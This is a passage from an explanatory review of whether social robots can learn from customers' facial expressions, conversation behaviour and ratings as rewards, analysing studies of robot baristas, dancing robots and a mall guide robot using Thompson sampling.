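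A bigger problem with applying these results to a shop robot is that every model also had the survey answers, including how much the participant had liked each partner's behaviour and how annoying they had found it. These two answers were the most useful inputs to the random forest that Candon examined. A robot that already has them from a customer hardly needs to look at the customer's face. The study doesn't show how well the models would have done using faces without the survey answers, which is what matters for customers who don't answer.

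Turning behaviour into a reward is difficult partly because the same person's face means different things at different times. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two datasets for studying this. One comes from the 72 people in the reminder experiment with the Nao robot, and the other from 40 people who had their portraits taken by Shutter, a small robot photographer. Shutter took six photographs of each person and performed four actions before each one, such as telling a joke or changing its pose. The researchers added up the facial action units as a rough measure of how expressive people were and looked at how it changed, but they did not train a model to predict anyone's opinion.

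People became less expressive over time. In the Nao game, the robot's first visit to the player's side of the screen drew a significantly stronger reaction than its sixth, although its strategy was the same. Reactions were weaker still in the last two games, but by then the robot came over only once, at the end, so the new strategy may explain the drop as much as boredom does. With Shutter, expressiveness fell slightly over the 24 actions, though the trend explained little of the variation. Expressiveness rose within each set of four actions before a photograph.

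A fixed rule such as "a big smile means success" would make a robot barista with regular customers appear to get worse every week. Even with strangers, if people warm up during a short conversation, as they did before each photograph, the robot will give too much credit to whatever it tends to do last.

### Can a barista tell whether you liked the service?

Besides giving occasional questionnaires, the robot barista ended each order by asking customers to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10, which let the researchers compare customers' ratings with their behaviour. Over six weeks, the robot recorded 186 interactions, of which 136 included answers to its questions. The researchers could use 112 of these, which had an average score of 7.25.

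They first tried to predict the score from the interaction data, such as how long the order took, how many turns it needed and how often the robot apologised. This produced no effective model. They then added what customers had told them when they signed up, and arrived at a model with seven variables that explained 34% of the variation in scores. In order of influence, satisfaction was higher when:

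1. the robot served the right drink;
2. the customer was a woman;
3. the customer was younger;
4. the customer had a less negative attitude to robots;
5. the customer drank less coffee in general;
6. the customer took fewer turns in the conversation;
7. the interaction was shorter.

(The fourth and fifth had equal influence.)

Explaining 34% of the variance in customers' scores only reduces the typical error in guessing a score from about 2.3 points to about 1.9. Adjusting for the number of variables lowers the 34% to about 29%. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* doesn't report a test on new customers, whose scores would probably be harder to predict, especially as many of the 112 scores came from repeat customers.

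Only the last two variables on the list are behaviour the robot could observe itself, and they had the least influence. The most influential one, whether the drink was right, came from asking the customer. In this study, behaviour was a poor substitute for stated satisfaction. The signs do make sense for a coffee machine, because 18 of the 21 people who stayed until the end described the robot as a tool, and people generally want a tool to be quick. Someone who had come for a chat might have been happier with a longer conversation.

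A customer's age or attitude to robots can't serve as a reward, because the robot's actions won't change it, but it can help correct the reward for differences between customers. If younger customers tend to give higher scores, the robot can subtract each customer's predicted score from their actual score before updating its policy. Otherwise, it might rate an action too highly because it happened to use that action with more young customers.

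### A ready-made reward

Each of these studies built its mapping for a single task, which is a lot of work to repeat for every new robot. Kingsford instead proposes the Social Reward Function, which any social robot could use. He argues that hand-written behaviour limits what robots can do and that nobody can simulate people well enough to train robots. Robots will therefore have to learn from real interactions, which requires a continuous reward. A shared reward would also give laboratories an agreed way to compare their robots, which they currently lack.

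He chose the cues by looking at what human infants seem to respond to from birth, such as faces, simple expressions and emotion in voices. He reasons that evolution gave children a head start in learning social skills, and that robots need the same head start. Learning would take too long with fewer cues, but adding more would build in the designer's own ideas of good behaviour, which may not hold in other cultures.

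Leaving out a part that rewards the robot for having people present, which Kingsford describes but does not include in the printed formula, the reward at each moment is

*r* = *k*_face (**w**_face · **x**_face) + *k*_voice (**w**_voice · **x**_voice)

Each **x** is a list of scores for different emotions, averaged over the recognisers for that channel. Each **w** is a list of weights that sets how good or bad each emotion is, and the two *k*s set how much the face and the voice count. He thinks people generally mean touch well, but he left it out because some robots have shapes that invite touching and would get more reward for no good reason.

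The designer still has to choose all the weights, so the reward function depends more on human opinion than its evolutionary origins suggest. The argument from infancy is also too weak, because even if babies are born able to notice a smile, that doesn't make a smile a reliable sign that a customer got what they came for.

Pandemic restrictions kept Kingsford from trying the function on a robot, so he tested it on 437 ten-second YouTube clips, found with searches such as "crying", "debate" and "senate hearing". Each clip had a human label from −2 to +2 for how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. The function's rewards had a correlation of 0.49 with these labels, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in them. The voice added very little to the result, since the correlation was 0.486 with the face alone and 0.14 with the voice alone.

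The labels record what an onlooker thought of each scene, and nobody asked the people in it whether they were satisfied. The function was also worst at neutral scenes, which a guide robot would see most. It often mistook lively but neutral speech for anger or fear, and on average it gave neutral clips a lower reward (−0.09) than slightly negative ones (−0.03). A customer calmly listening to directions has a fairly neutral face, so a robot trained on this reward might learn to avoid such customers in favour of mildly unhappy ones.

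## When does a robot misread its customers?

A robot misreads a customer when its reward is high for an encounter the customer thought was bad, or low for one the customer thought was good. Better equipment prevents only some misreadings, because the software can detect a smile correctly and the designer can still be wrong about what the smile means.

### Smiling at mistakes

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) asked 11 people to teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance. The participants believed the study was about how well untrained people can teach robots, but the researchers had programmed the robot to make one obvious mistake, either adding three extra moves for a limb or doing a single move and skipping to the end. The robot also made some unplanned mistakes when its motion sensor misread a move. After each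 attempt, it asked whether it had danced correctly, and the participant answered "affirmative" or "negative". The researchers could then compare this answer with how the participant had behaved while watching.

Two people went through the videos and counted reactions. The table gives the average number of times each reaction occurred while the robot danced the moves for one limb.

| Reaction | Robot correct | Robot wrong |
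|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Scrunched eyebrows | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Glance away | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |

In their discussion, Hayes and colleagues associate smiles and nods with correct dancing, but on average their participants smiled and nodded about twice as often when the dancing was wrong. Amusement may explain some of the smiles, since a few participants seemed to find the first mistake funny and later ones less so. The nods are harder to explain, though participants did more of almost everything when the robot made mistakes.

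The counts are too small to support much more than that. One participant was far more expressive than the rest and could account for much of any difference. The researchers also couldn't tell exactly when people noticed a mistake, so they counted every reaction during that limb's moves as a reaction to the mistake, including any that came before it.

One participant frowned for a few seconds, sighed, closed their eyes, glanced away and frowned again, then told the robot that it had danced correctly. A robot that learned from faces would have recorded a failure. The spoken verdict may not be reliable either, because when the researchers first tried the task, some people ignored mistakes to move on.

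Smiles were just as ambiguous in a public setting. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for three weeks. It served 49 people in 39 interactions and made 43 errors, some planned and some not. People smiled at 60% of the errors, and they smiled at some other point in 62% of the interactions. Interactions lasted more than five minutes on average, while the first reaction to an error lasted only about ten seconds, so people probably smiled more per minute around errors than at other times.

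Some cues were much clearer. People grimaced at 21% of the coffee robot's errors and stepped in to help after 44%, and did neither at any other time. Head shakes were similarly clear in the dance study. But a robot that relied on any one of these cues would miss most of its errors.

Surprise can also accompany either failure or success. People looked shocked at 23% of the coffee robot's errors but in only 3% of interactions outside errors. In *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026), 41 participants looked for items in a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley of emergency supplies, which guided them with lights and speech. When describing their own feelings, they associated success with surprise, relief and confidence, and failure with confusion, annoyance and frustration. Success may well have surprised them because the cart was designed to fail in four trials out of five. As failures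 accumulated, participants reported less confusion and more frustration, so a detector that relied on confusion would have worked less well later in the session.

### Companions, phones and passers-by

In the hallway study, people smiled at the robot, each other, passers-by and their phones. They looked away in 56% of interactions without errors, which Stiber and colleagues attribute to people walking past. If the robot had treated looking away as boredom, it would have received a lower reward because of the passers-by. It would also misread a customer who keeps checking the time because their train is about to leave.

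Groups make the problem worse, but they also provide more information. Groups at the coffee robot spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, compared with three for people on their own, and made 4.2 irrelevant remarks a minute, compared with 0.1. But groups also said something informative about 96% of the errors they saw, such as what had gone wrong or why, compared with 15% for people on their own. Software that could follow the conversation would therefore get a lot of useful information from a group, while a laughter detector would mostly pick up that the customer was with friends.

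A bandit does not record who was there, so if it happens to choose one arm more often on a Sunday full of families, the families' laughter counts towards that arm.

### Whose faces can software read?

Many designers buy a robot with emotion recognition built in, or download a model that somebody else has trained. Gunes and Churamani criticise this practice. Most such models sort faces into happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust. They learn from still pictures collected online and cropped to the face, and crowd workers labelled these pictures without seeing what the person was doing. Gunes and Churamani took models trained on public datasets and tried them on people doing office-like tasks. The models labelled people who were concentrating as "surprised" or in a negative mood.

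A customer following directions is also concentrating, so a guide robot with this kind of software could record failures when people listen closely. More training on relevant data helps. Gunes and Churamani's group collected recordings of work-like tasks in three European countries and found that models could infer workers' moods from them, although the results varied with task and setting. Nobody has shown that a model trained on office tasks would work at an information desk.

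Gunes and Churamani also argue that the six categories are mostly irrelevant to real interactions with robots, however accurately software assigns them. This is a serious objection to using emotion as a reward, as Kingsford's Social Reward Function does. An operator wants to know whether the customer can now find the shop, and can't tell that from a label of "happy" or "surprised".

The training pictures mostly show young and middle-aged adults, and Gunes and Churamani report that models trained on them do worse with children and older people, who are both common in shopping malls. Hayes and colleagues point out that nodding and shaking the head may have different meanings in different cultures, so even the clearest cue in their study might not work in another country.

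People also differ in how visibly they react. Participants in the dance study produced an average of 32 reactions each. The most expressive produced 77.5 (an average of the two coders' counts), while three showed hardly any, even when they told the robot it had made a mistake. Disability can also limit visible reactions. Parkinson's disease can make a face less mobile, and some autistic people avoid eye contact, so a rule that rewards smiles and gaze would count these customers as dissatisfied.

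### Missing the reaction altogether

People filmed the coffee robot with their phones in 44% of interactions, which hid their faces. Most repeat visitors stopped filming, which suggests that people filmed partly because the robot was new to them. The people filming may therefore have been some of the most interested, but a robot that counted smiles would miss theirs.

Sometimes the sensor works well but is in the wrong place. Gunes and Churamani describe a study in which 30 people played a memory game while wearing a heart-rate sensor on the chest and a muscle sensor on the arm they played with. As the game got harder, the players visibly tensed their other hand, which rested in their lap without a sensor. The researchers tried several machine-learning methods on the sensor data, without promising results. They concluded that one should study how people express a feeling before deciding how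 to measure it.

A robot can also miss a reaction if it stops watching too soon. People at the coffee robot reacted an average of 19 seconds after an error first became visible, and the times varied very widely. A designer who used the taxi experiment's window of under four seconds would miss many of these reactions and record that nothing had happened.

### Silence and leaving

Customers don't always react to a robot's errors, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that an encounter went well. People reacted to 42 of the coffee robot's 43 errors, so silence would have been decent evidence of success there. But they were waiting for a drink they had ordered, which may have made them more likely to react. In the conversations that Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) recorded for *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, a competition to detect robot errors from people's behaviour, users let some errors pass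 without any visible reaction. Someone who expects a robot to be a bit slow may not react to a delay.

Leaving is also hard to interpret, because a person who walks away may trust the robot to finish or may have given up on it. People walked away at 7% of the coffee robot's errors and in 10% of interactions at other times. Some repeat visitors lost interest once the robot was familiar, and looked at their phones or walked off to let it make the coffee. People also did these things after the robot had made several errors in one visit.

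A guide robot would face the same ambiguity. A customer who walks off before the robot finishes speaking may have spotted the shop they wanted, so counting early departures as failures can penalise good directions, as can counting missing ratings as failures. Counting every early departure as a success would reward the robot even when it had driven the customer away.

### How well can software spot a robot's mistakes?

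Recent competitions give some idea of how accurate the software is. Cao and colleagues used nearly 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a smart speaker. The organisers supplied measurements of faces, head movements and speech, and a baseline, a fairly simple model for entrants to beat. The baseline was right 83% of the time about whether the robot had made an error in a short stretch of conversation. But only about 11% of the stretches contained an error, so a model that never reported one would have scored about 89% on a similar mix.

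On continuous conversations, the baseline caught 40% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms. Based on the published scores, it caught about 34 errors, so about five in six alarms were false. A second baseline looked for moments when the person tried to interrupt and correct the robot. It judged 97% of the stretches correctly, but caught only 9 of the 31 attempts and raised 97 false alarms. Two teams beat these results.

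The next competition, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 45 people's own webcams as they watched short videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. The organisers trained a baseline model on 36 of the people and tested whether it could tell from the other nine people's faces if they were watching a failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on the other videos, was 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Three teams beat the organisers' baselines, but the paper doesn't give their scores.

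These baselines were meant for others to improve on, so they don't show the limit of what software can do. But the task was in one respect easier than judging satisfaction, because the researchers knew which videos showed a failure. A customer may forgive a robot's mistake, or be annoyed by correct directions to a shop that turns out to be closed.

### What misreading does to learning

The damage depends on whether the detector makes the same errors with every arm. Two quantities describe those errors. Sensitivity is the share of pleased customers whom the detector records as pleased, and specificity is the share of displeased customers whom it records as displeased. If an arm pleases a share *p* of customers, its measured success rate is

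sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first part comes from pleased customers whom the detector reads correctly, and the second from displeased customers whom it mistakes for pleased ones. When sensitivity and specificity are the same for two arms, subtracting one arm's measured rate from the other's gives

measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When both rates are 80%, as with the detector described earlier that judged four in five customers correctly, the multiplier is 0.6, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. The number of customers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 2.8 times as many (1/0.6²), or about 1,100 per arm instead of 390. That is a lot of customers for a robot that meets a hundred people a day, but the robot still tends towards the better arm.

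If sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the multiplier is zero and no amount of data will help. If they add up to less than 100%, the multiplier is negative and the robot learns to prefer the wrong arm. Smiles in the dance study may have been such a cue. If we treat the averages in the table as probabilities, a smile has a sensitivity of 7% and a specificity of 85% as a sign of correct dancing, so the multiplier is −0.08. At that value, a robot rewarded for smiles would slowly learn to dance badly. A study of eleven people is too small to establish that this would happen, but it is a good reason to test a cue before using it as a reward.

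Errors that differ between arms (the actions the robot chooses between) are more dangerous, because pleased customers can show a cue more often than displeased ones with every arm, and the cue can still rank the arms wrongly. In an invented example, arm A pleases 60% of customers and arm B pleases 50%. With either arm, 70% of pleased customers smile. Among displeased customers, 10% smile with A and 40% smile with B, because B's mistakes are funny. Overall, 46% of customers smile with A and 55% with B, so smiles rank B higher even though A pleases more people.

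| Out of 100 customers | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 60 | 50 |
| Pleased and smiling | 42 | 35 |
| Displeased but smiling | 4 | 20 |
| All smiling | 46 | 55 |

The robot will learn to prefer B. With either arm, a smiling customer is more likely to be pleased than one who isn't smiling, so a designer who checked each arm separately would find nothing wrong. More data makes the robot surer of the wrong answer. After 100 customers with each arm, B has the higher smile rate about nine times in ten, and after 1,000 it almost always does. B overtakes A as soon as its mistakes are funny enough to make more than 22% of its displeased customers smile.

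An operator who knew how often pleased and displeased customers smile for each arm could correct the error. For B, 40% of displeased customers and 70% of pleased customers smile. Subtracting 40 from the measured smile rate of 55% leaves 15 points, and dividing that by the 30-point difference between the two groups gives the true share of pleased customers, 50%. But to learn those smile rates, the operator would have to ask some of each arm's customers whether they were pleased.

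Differences between customers can also reverse the ranking, even when the detector treats both arms alike. Suppose half the customers are older, and 70% of them like slow speech while 50% like fast speech. Among the younger half, 50% like slow speech and 60% like fast speech. Slow speech is better by 5 points overall. But if the multiplier is 0.2 for older faces and 0.6 for younger ones, the older customers' 20-point preference shrinks to 4 and the younger customers' 10-point preference to 6. Fast speech then scores a point higher overall, so the robot adapts to the younger customers, whose faces its software reads better.

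### How much do context and personal baselines help?

Robots, like people, can consider what caused a smile before judging what it means. Stiber and colleagues suggest that a robot could use gaze to work out what people are reacting to, or give more weight to a reaction that several members of a group share. A robot could also learn how each person normally behaves and look for departures from that.

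In *REPAIR-Bench*, Pioldi, Batra and colleagues (2026) used the crash-cart recordings to test the value of history. Their models had to detect from a person's face and head movements whether the robot had already failed in that trial, a task the researchers say even human observers often find hard. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on a person's own data helps. They filmed 25 people in a laboratory watching videos with and without errors, and compared models trained on other people with models trained on part of the same person's data.

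The table shows the balanced accuracy in each case. It also shows how much data a bandit would need, relative to one with perfect readings, if its reward were this accurate and its errors were the same for every arm.

| Information added | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Data needed without it | Data needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summaries of earlier trials (Pioldi and colleagues) | 68% | 69% | 7.7 times | 6.9 times |
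| A model with a memory of earlier trials (Pioldi and colleagues) | 68% | 80% | 7.7 times | 2.8 times |
| The person's own earlier reactions, from an ordinary camera (Parreira and colleagues) | 63% | 79% | 14 times | 3 times |

Both of these large improvements would probably be smaller in practice. Pioldi and colleagues tried many designs and appear to have used the same people to choose the best one and to measure its accuracy. A similar model with an extra level scored only 66%. The successful model's memory also recorded whether each earlier trial had failed, which a robot in a shop often wouldn't know.

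In the video study, the personal models trained on 5% of each person's data, or about 15 seconds, and used another 20% for validation. The researchers picked the training data at random, so a model could be trained on one moment of a reaction and tested on the next, which is much easier than recognising a new reaction from the same person. A camera worn around the neck raised the personal models' accuracy to 85%, but customers are unlikely to put one on just to ask a robot a quick question.

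A mall robot would struggle to build a personal baseline from one short encounter, because it would have no data on which of the customer's expressions went with a good answer. It could more easily compare the customer's face at the end of the encounter with their face at the start. That would help with people who always smile or never do, but not with arm B, whose funny mistakes make customers smile more than they did when they arrived.

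Asking the customer helps with that problem. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system that asks a question when a person seems to react to the robot. They used it on a robot arm that helped people assemble a bench and pack boxes. If software detected a possible reaction in someone's face or speech while the robot was moving, or within three seconds after it moved, the robot paused and asked something like "Is everything going according to plan?" The system ignored reactions at other times. If the person said yes, the system temporarily required stronger facial evidence before asking again, which is a simple form of personal baseline.

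Of the 28 participants, 14 used this system and the rest used one that relied on people to report errors. The new system caught every error that its users said they had noticed. It detected 38.5% of these errors from users' reactions in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task, and users reported the rest themselves. It was also about two seconds faster on average than the other system. The robot sometimes asked when nothing was wrong, but people generally took this well, and some said it made the robot seem more like a teammate.

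A guide robot could use the same approach to check an ambiguous smile before counting it as a success. The customer's answer would be an explicit reward and, like other explicit rewards, might be polite rather than truthful. A few participants felt uncomfortable telling the robot about its mistake, and one was relieved when it noticed by itself. The robot also has to ask before the customer leaves, which is difficult when leaving is the behaviour it needs to interpret.

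## Do ratings and conversation behaviour teach a robot different things?

Song and colleagues ran their mall study to answer this question. Their robot learned how to talk to customers three times, once from ratings and twice from customers' behaviour in the conversation, and it developed different habits each time. They concluded that the choice of reward had changed what the robot learned, but data in the paper's appendix make that conclusion much less certain.

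### The robot and its three rewards

The robot, Sota, is a childlike humanoid 28 cm tall. It stood next to the floor map on the second and third floors of the mall for about eight hours a day. When its camera detected someone nearby, it greeted them. A language model then used information about the mall to write its answers. A screen showed maps.

At the start of each encounter, Thompson sampling picked one of the six arms. For slow, normal and fast speech, the researchers ran the speech synthesiser at 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times its default speed. *Practical Insights into Designing Context-Aware Robot Voice Parameters in the Wild* (Koike, Okafuji and Song, 2026) used the same settings, apparently in the same mall, and put them at about 120, 150 and 230 words a minute. "Normal" here means the setting these researchers usually use. To vary the level of detail, the researchers instructed the language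 model to give either short sentences with only the key points or longer answers with examples and explanations.

The robot learned from one of three rewards at a time, each of them a plain success or failure:

- **Rating:** the customer gave the encounter at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet.
- **Closing:** the conversation reached a farewell or a thank-you.
- **Turns:** the customer and the robot each spoke at least twice.

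The criterion for turns is easy to meet. The robot's greeting counts as its first turn, so a customer who asks where the toilets are, hears the answer and says "thanks" meets both the turn and closing criteria.

The three researchers who voted on closing also voted on turns. The study therefore tests what a robot learns from these rewards when people judge the behaviour, without the errors that the robot's own microphone and camera would add. The researchers knew the study's purpose and could presumably tell how fast the robot was talking, which may have swayed some borderline votes.

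Each reward had its own run, planned as 30 opening encounters followed by 450 in which Thompson sampling chose the arm. Because of missing data, the run that used turns as its reward had 467 encounters instead of 480, and only 19 of them were opening encounters. The three runs had 1,427 encounters in total.

### What the robot learned in each run

The table shows how often the robot chose each arm and how often that arm succeeded, with the opening encounters included.

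| Arm | Rating: chosen | Rating: success | Closing: chosen | Closing: success | Turns: chosen | Turns: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 9.2% | 40.9% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 42.4% | 59.6% |
| Slow, detailed | 8.1% | 48.7% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 25.0% |
| Normal, concise | 20.4% | 63.3% | 30.8% | 39.2% | 21.2% | 55.6% |
| Normal, detailed | 50.0% | 60.8% | 21.9% | 36.2% | 3.9% | 50.0% |
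| Fast, concise | 3.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% | 38.6% | 5.8% | 44.4% |
| Fast, detailed | 9.0% | 55.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 25.1% | 59.8% |

With ratings as the reward, the robot spoke at normal speed in 70% of encounters. It mostly gave detailed answers, because that option was ahead in the first half of the run. Concise answers at normal speed overtook it later and had the highest success rate by the end.

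With closing as the reward, concise speech at normal speed ranked first on both measures. The robot almost stopped using slow or fast detailed speech, which never led to a closing. With turns as the reward, it mostly used two very different styles, slow and concise or fast and detailed.

Song and colleagues suggest that customers rate normal speed highly because it is familiar and easy to follow, and that customers differ in how much detail they want. They also suggest that concise answers at normal speed might lead to a clean ending because customers get what they need and can go. Slow, concise speech might keep people talking because it makes the robot seem careful and unhurried, while fast, detailed speech might do so because it is entertaining and gives them more to respond to.

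These are reasonable guesses, but the study doesn't test them directly. It's also easy to explain whichever arm does best. If fast, concise speech had done best on closing, one could have said that busy shoppers like a robot that gets to the point.

### Would the robot have learned the same thing twice?

Many of the differences between arms are small. Under the rating reward, the two normal-speed arms are 2.5 points apart, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Song and colleagues say the closing reward "strongly favored" concise speech at normal speed, but fast, concise speech was only 0.6 points behind.

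How often the robot chose an arm is even weaker evidence, because Thompson sampling can strongly favour one of two equally good arms by chance. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, simulated 20,000 runs of 10,000 tries each, using two arms with the same success rate. The same arm got almost all the tries in some runs and almost none in others.

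The reason is easiest to see when both arms always succeed. If the robot has tried one arm *m* times and the other *n* times, the chance that it picks the first arm next is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2). After nine tries of one arm and one of the other, it has a 10 in 12 chance of picking the first again. Each success makes the robot more confident in the arm it already uses, and it rarely tries the other arm, so it gets little evidence that the other works just as well. Kalvit and Zeevi proved that in this case every possible split of the tries is equally likely.

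In *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025), another 10,000 simulated runs with two equal arms gave one arm anywhere from none to all of the choices, with the shares spread roughly evenly across that range. *Thompson sampling* (2026) proves, for a generalised version of the method, that this instability occurs whenever two or more arms tie for best. So although the robot with the rating reward chose detailed answers at normal speed more than twice as often as concise ones, this is very weak evidence of which customers preferred.

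This is a serious problem because Song and colleagues ran each reward only once, so there is no way to know how much two runs with the same reward would have differed.

The early encounters seem to have had a lot of influence. In the last run, normal, concise speech succeeded in four of its first five tries. Three other arms (slow and concise, normal and detailed, fast and concise) each succeeded in three, and the remaining two in none. By the end, how often the robot had chosen each of the six arms followed the same order.

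The turns run followed the same pattern. Slow, concise speech succeeded in all of its first four tries, and normal, concise speech and fast, detailed speech each succeeded in all of their first three. The robot went on to choose those three arms in 89% of the encounters. The other arms had two, one and no successes in their first three tries, and the robot's choices ranked them in the same order. In both runs, the robot never ended up choosing an arm more often than one with a better opening record.

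Good arms tend to start well, so some agreement is expected. But three to five customers per arm is a very small sample, and one talkative family could skew it. Song and colleagues argue that the missing opening encounters are unlikely to have mattered much, but the larger worry is that so much seems to have depended on the opening encounters they did have.

Two of the three runs also took place at the same time on different floors, and the third started when one of them had finished. More restaurants on one floor, or a rainy day, could therefore have favoured a particular arm in one run but not in the others. The hardware and arms were the same for every reward, but the customers differed, although Song and colleagues describe the comparison as controlled and the environment as the same. Switching rewards from one customer to the next would have spread the floors and days evenly over all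 three.

### Fast speech wins in the appendix

Song and colleagues also ran the robot for 450 encounters in which it picked arms at random instead of learning. Each arm has the same number of encounters under all three rewards, so the researchers appear to have scored one set of encounters in three ways.

| Arm | Encounters | Rating | Closing | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 74 | 41.9% | 27.0% | 40.5% |
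| Slow, detailed | 72 | 40.3% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| Normal, concise | 78 | 62.8% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Normal, detailed | 76 | 56.6% | 43.4% | 64.5% |
| Fast, concise | 76 | 73.7% | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Fast, detailed | 74 | 71.6% | 47.3% | 75.7% |

The two fast-speech arms scored highest on every reward. With the concise and detailed arms combined at each speed, all three rewards rose with speech speed. Ratings were high after 41% of encounters with slow speech, 60% with normal speech and 73% with fast speech. The figures for closing were 28%, 34% and 49%, and for turns 46%, 56% and 71%. On each reward, a gap this large between slow and fast speech would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

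This is nearly the opposite of what the robot learned. Normal, concise speech was the best arm in the closing run but is the worst on closing here. Slow, concise speech was the robot's preferred arm in the turns run but comes last on turns here. Fast, concise speech had the lowest success rate in the rating run but has the highest rating here.

Most of the random encounters took place on holidays, unlike the learning runs, so any difference between the two may not be due to learning. The arms can still be compared within the random encounters, because the robot picked at random and so used each arm with roughly the same mixture of customers. All three rewards came from the same customers, so differences of floor and day can't explain any disagreement between the rewards. This comparison is the paper's best evidence on whether the rewards favour different behaviour.

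It comes from a single crowd, with fewer than 80 encounters per arm, so it can't distinguish between the two fast arms or establish that weekday customers like fast speech.

Nor is there any sign that learning paid off. Adding up the arms gives these overall success rates:

| Reward | While learning | Picking arms at random |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Closing | 35.8% | 36.9% |
| Turns | 57.0% | 57.8% |

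If weekday customers had responded like holiday ones, a robot that had learned to speak fast would have earned high ratings more than 70% of the time. Either weekday customers wanted something else, or the robot settled on the wrong arms early and seldom retried the others, or both. In the rating run, it tried fast, concise speech only 16 times and succeeded six times. When the robot drops an arm after a run of failures, the arm's recorded success rate can be lower than its true rate.

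Koike and colleagues offer hints about why the crowds might differ. They interviewed six people who had tried the robot, some of whom wanted it to speak faster when they were in a hurry and to keep things short when others were waiting. Over eight days, they then asked 725 visitors whether it had spoken too slowly or too fast. Increasing the speed changed visitors' answers more when there were bystanders, and also when the conversation was longer.

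Weekday visitors also seemed more sensitive to speed than weekend visitors, although the difference wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06). If the difference is real, it might help explain why fast speech did worse on weekdays. But people can notice that a robot speaks fast without disliking it, and Koike and colleagues did not ask about satisfaction. Noise is a less likely explanation, because the background level was typically 65 to 70 decibels on both weekdays and weekends, even though the people they interviewed expected weekends to be louder.

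### Do detailed answers stop people from saying goodbye?

Song and colleagues call the two zeros under closing in the learning runs "telling". They suggest that detailed answers prolong the conversation or open new topics, so that it never reaches a simple ending.

The zeros come from 17 encounters. Slow, detailed speech failed in all nine of its encounters, and fast, detailed speech failed in all eight. Ten of these failures were opening tries. Thompson sampling then chose the two styles in only seven of the next 450 encounters, so neither had many more chances to succeed.

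The explanation also fits poorly with the third detailed arm. In the same run, detailed answers at normal speed led to a closing in 38 of 105 encounters (36.2%), about the average for the run. If detail itself prevented people from saying goodbye, this arm's closing rate should have been low too.

In the random encounters, slow, detailed speech led to a closing 29.2% of the time and fast, detailed speech 47.3%. Across all three speeds, 40% of encounters with detailed answers ended in a closing, compared with 34% with concise ones. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that detail makes a closing less likely.

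Bad luck alone probably doesn't explain the zeros. If fast, detailed speech really succeeded 47.3% of the time, the chance of eight straight failures would be 0.527⁸, or about 0.6%. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 47.3% raises this only to about 0.9%. For slow, detailed speech, the chance of nine straight failures would be about 4.5%. More likely, something about those encounters was different. Seventeen encounters are too few to show whether, for example, the first tries fell in a busy hour when people were just passing through, or weekday customers really do walk away from a long answer given at an unusual speed.

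An operator who read only the main results might ban detailed answers to get more polite endings. In the holiday crowd, the ban would have removed the second- and third-best arms for producing polite endings.

### Crowds, companions and reasons for stopping

Song and colleagues also wanted to know whether the best way of speaking depends on the situation. Four coders watched the videos and noted whether the customer was alone, whether there were bystanders, and whether the customer asked for directions. They also judged why the customer had stopped: to get something done ("function"), to try out what the robot could do ("experiment"), out of curiosity, or for "education". The coders found this motivation difficult to judge. More than one coder checked about 10% of the encounters, and their agreement about motivation had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect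 agreement.

The researchers then fitted a regression model for each reward to estimate how the arm and the circumstances change the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The models also include interactions, which measure whether a circumstance matters more with one arm than with another. The results led to specific advice, such as giving detailed answers at normal speed to people on their own, and avoiding that arm in crowds if the goal is to keep people talking.

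Every estimate in these results uses slow, concise speech as its baseline. Song and colleagues report that being alone multiplied the odds of a high rating by 0.21, and they describe this as a general effect. But because the model includes interactions, the figure applies only to slow, concise speech. For detailed answers at normal speed, multiplying 0.21 by the interaction of 7.03 gives about 1.5, so people on their own had slightly better odds of giving a high rating than groups did. It is safer to say that people on their own didn't like slow, concise speech, and even that result is only just significant.

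The figures for education are easy to misread in the same way. Education visitors' odds of rating fast, detailed speech highly were only about 2.2 times those of people who had come to get something done, even though the interaction is 18.3. The interaction has to be multiplied by the ratio for slow, concise speech, where education visitors' odds of giving a high rating were about an eighth of the other group's.

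Song and colleagues attribute the education result to these visitors looking for information and being willing to take it in. That explanation doesn't fit the category very well, because Koike and colleagues, who use the same four motivations, define education as a parent or other carer helping a child to experience the robot. The child may have enjoyed hearing the robot talk fast, while the parent may have wanted to get on with the shopping.

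Many combinations of arm and circumstance were also very rare. Only 11.6% of the visitors in Koike and colleagues' survey were alone. If the same was true here, about nine of the 78 random encounters with normal, concise speech involved a lone visitor. Under the closing reward, the estimated interaction between that arm and being alone is 14.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 190. Curious visitors were rarer still, and the model couldn't estimate most of the interactions involving them under the closing reward.

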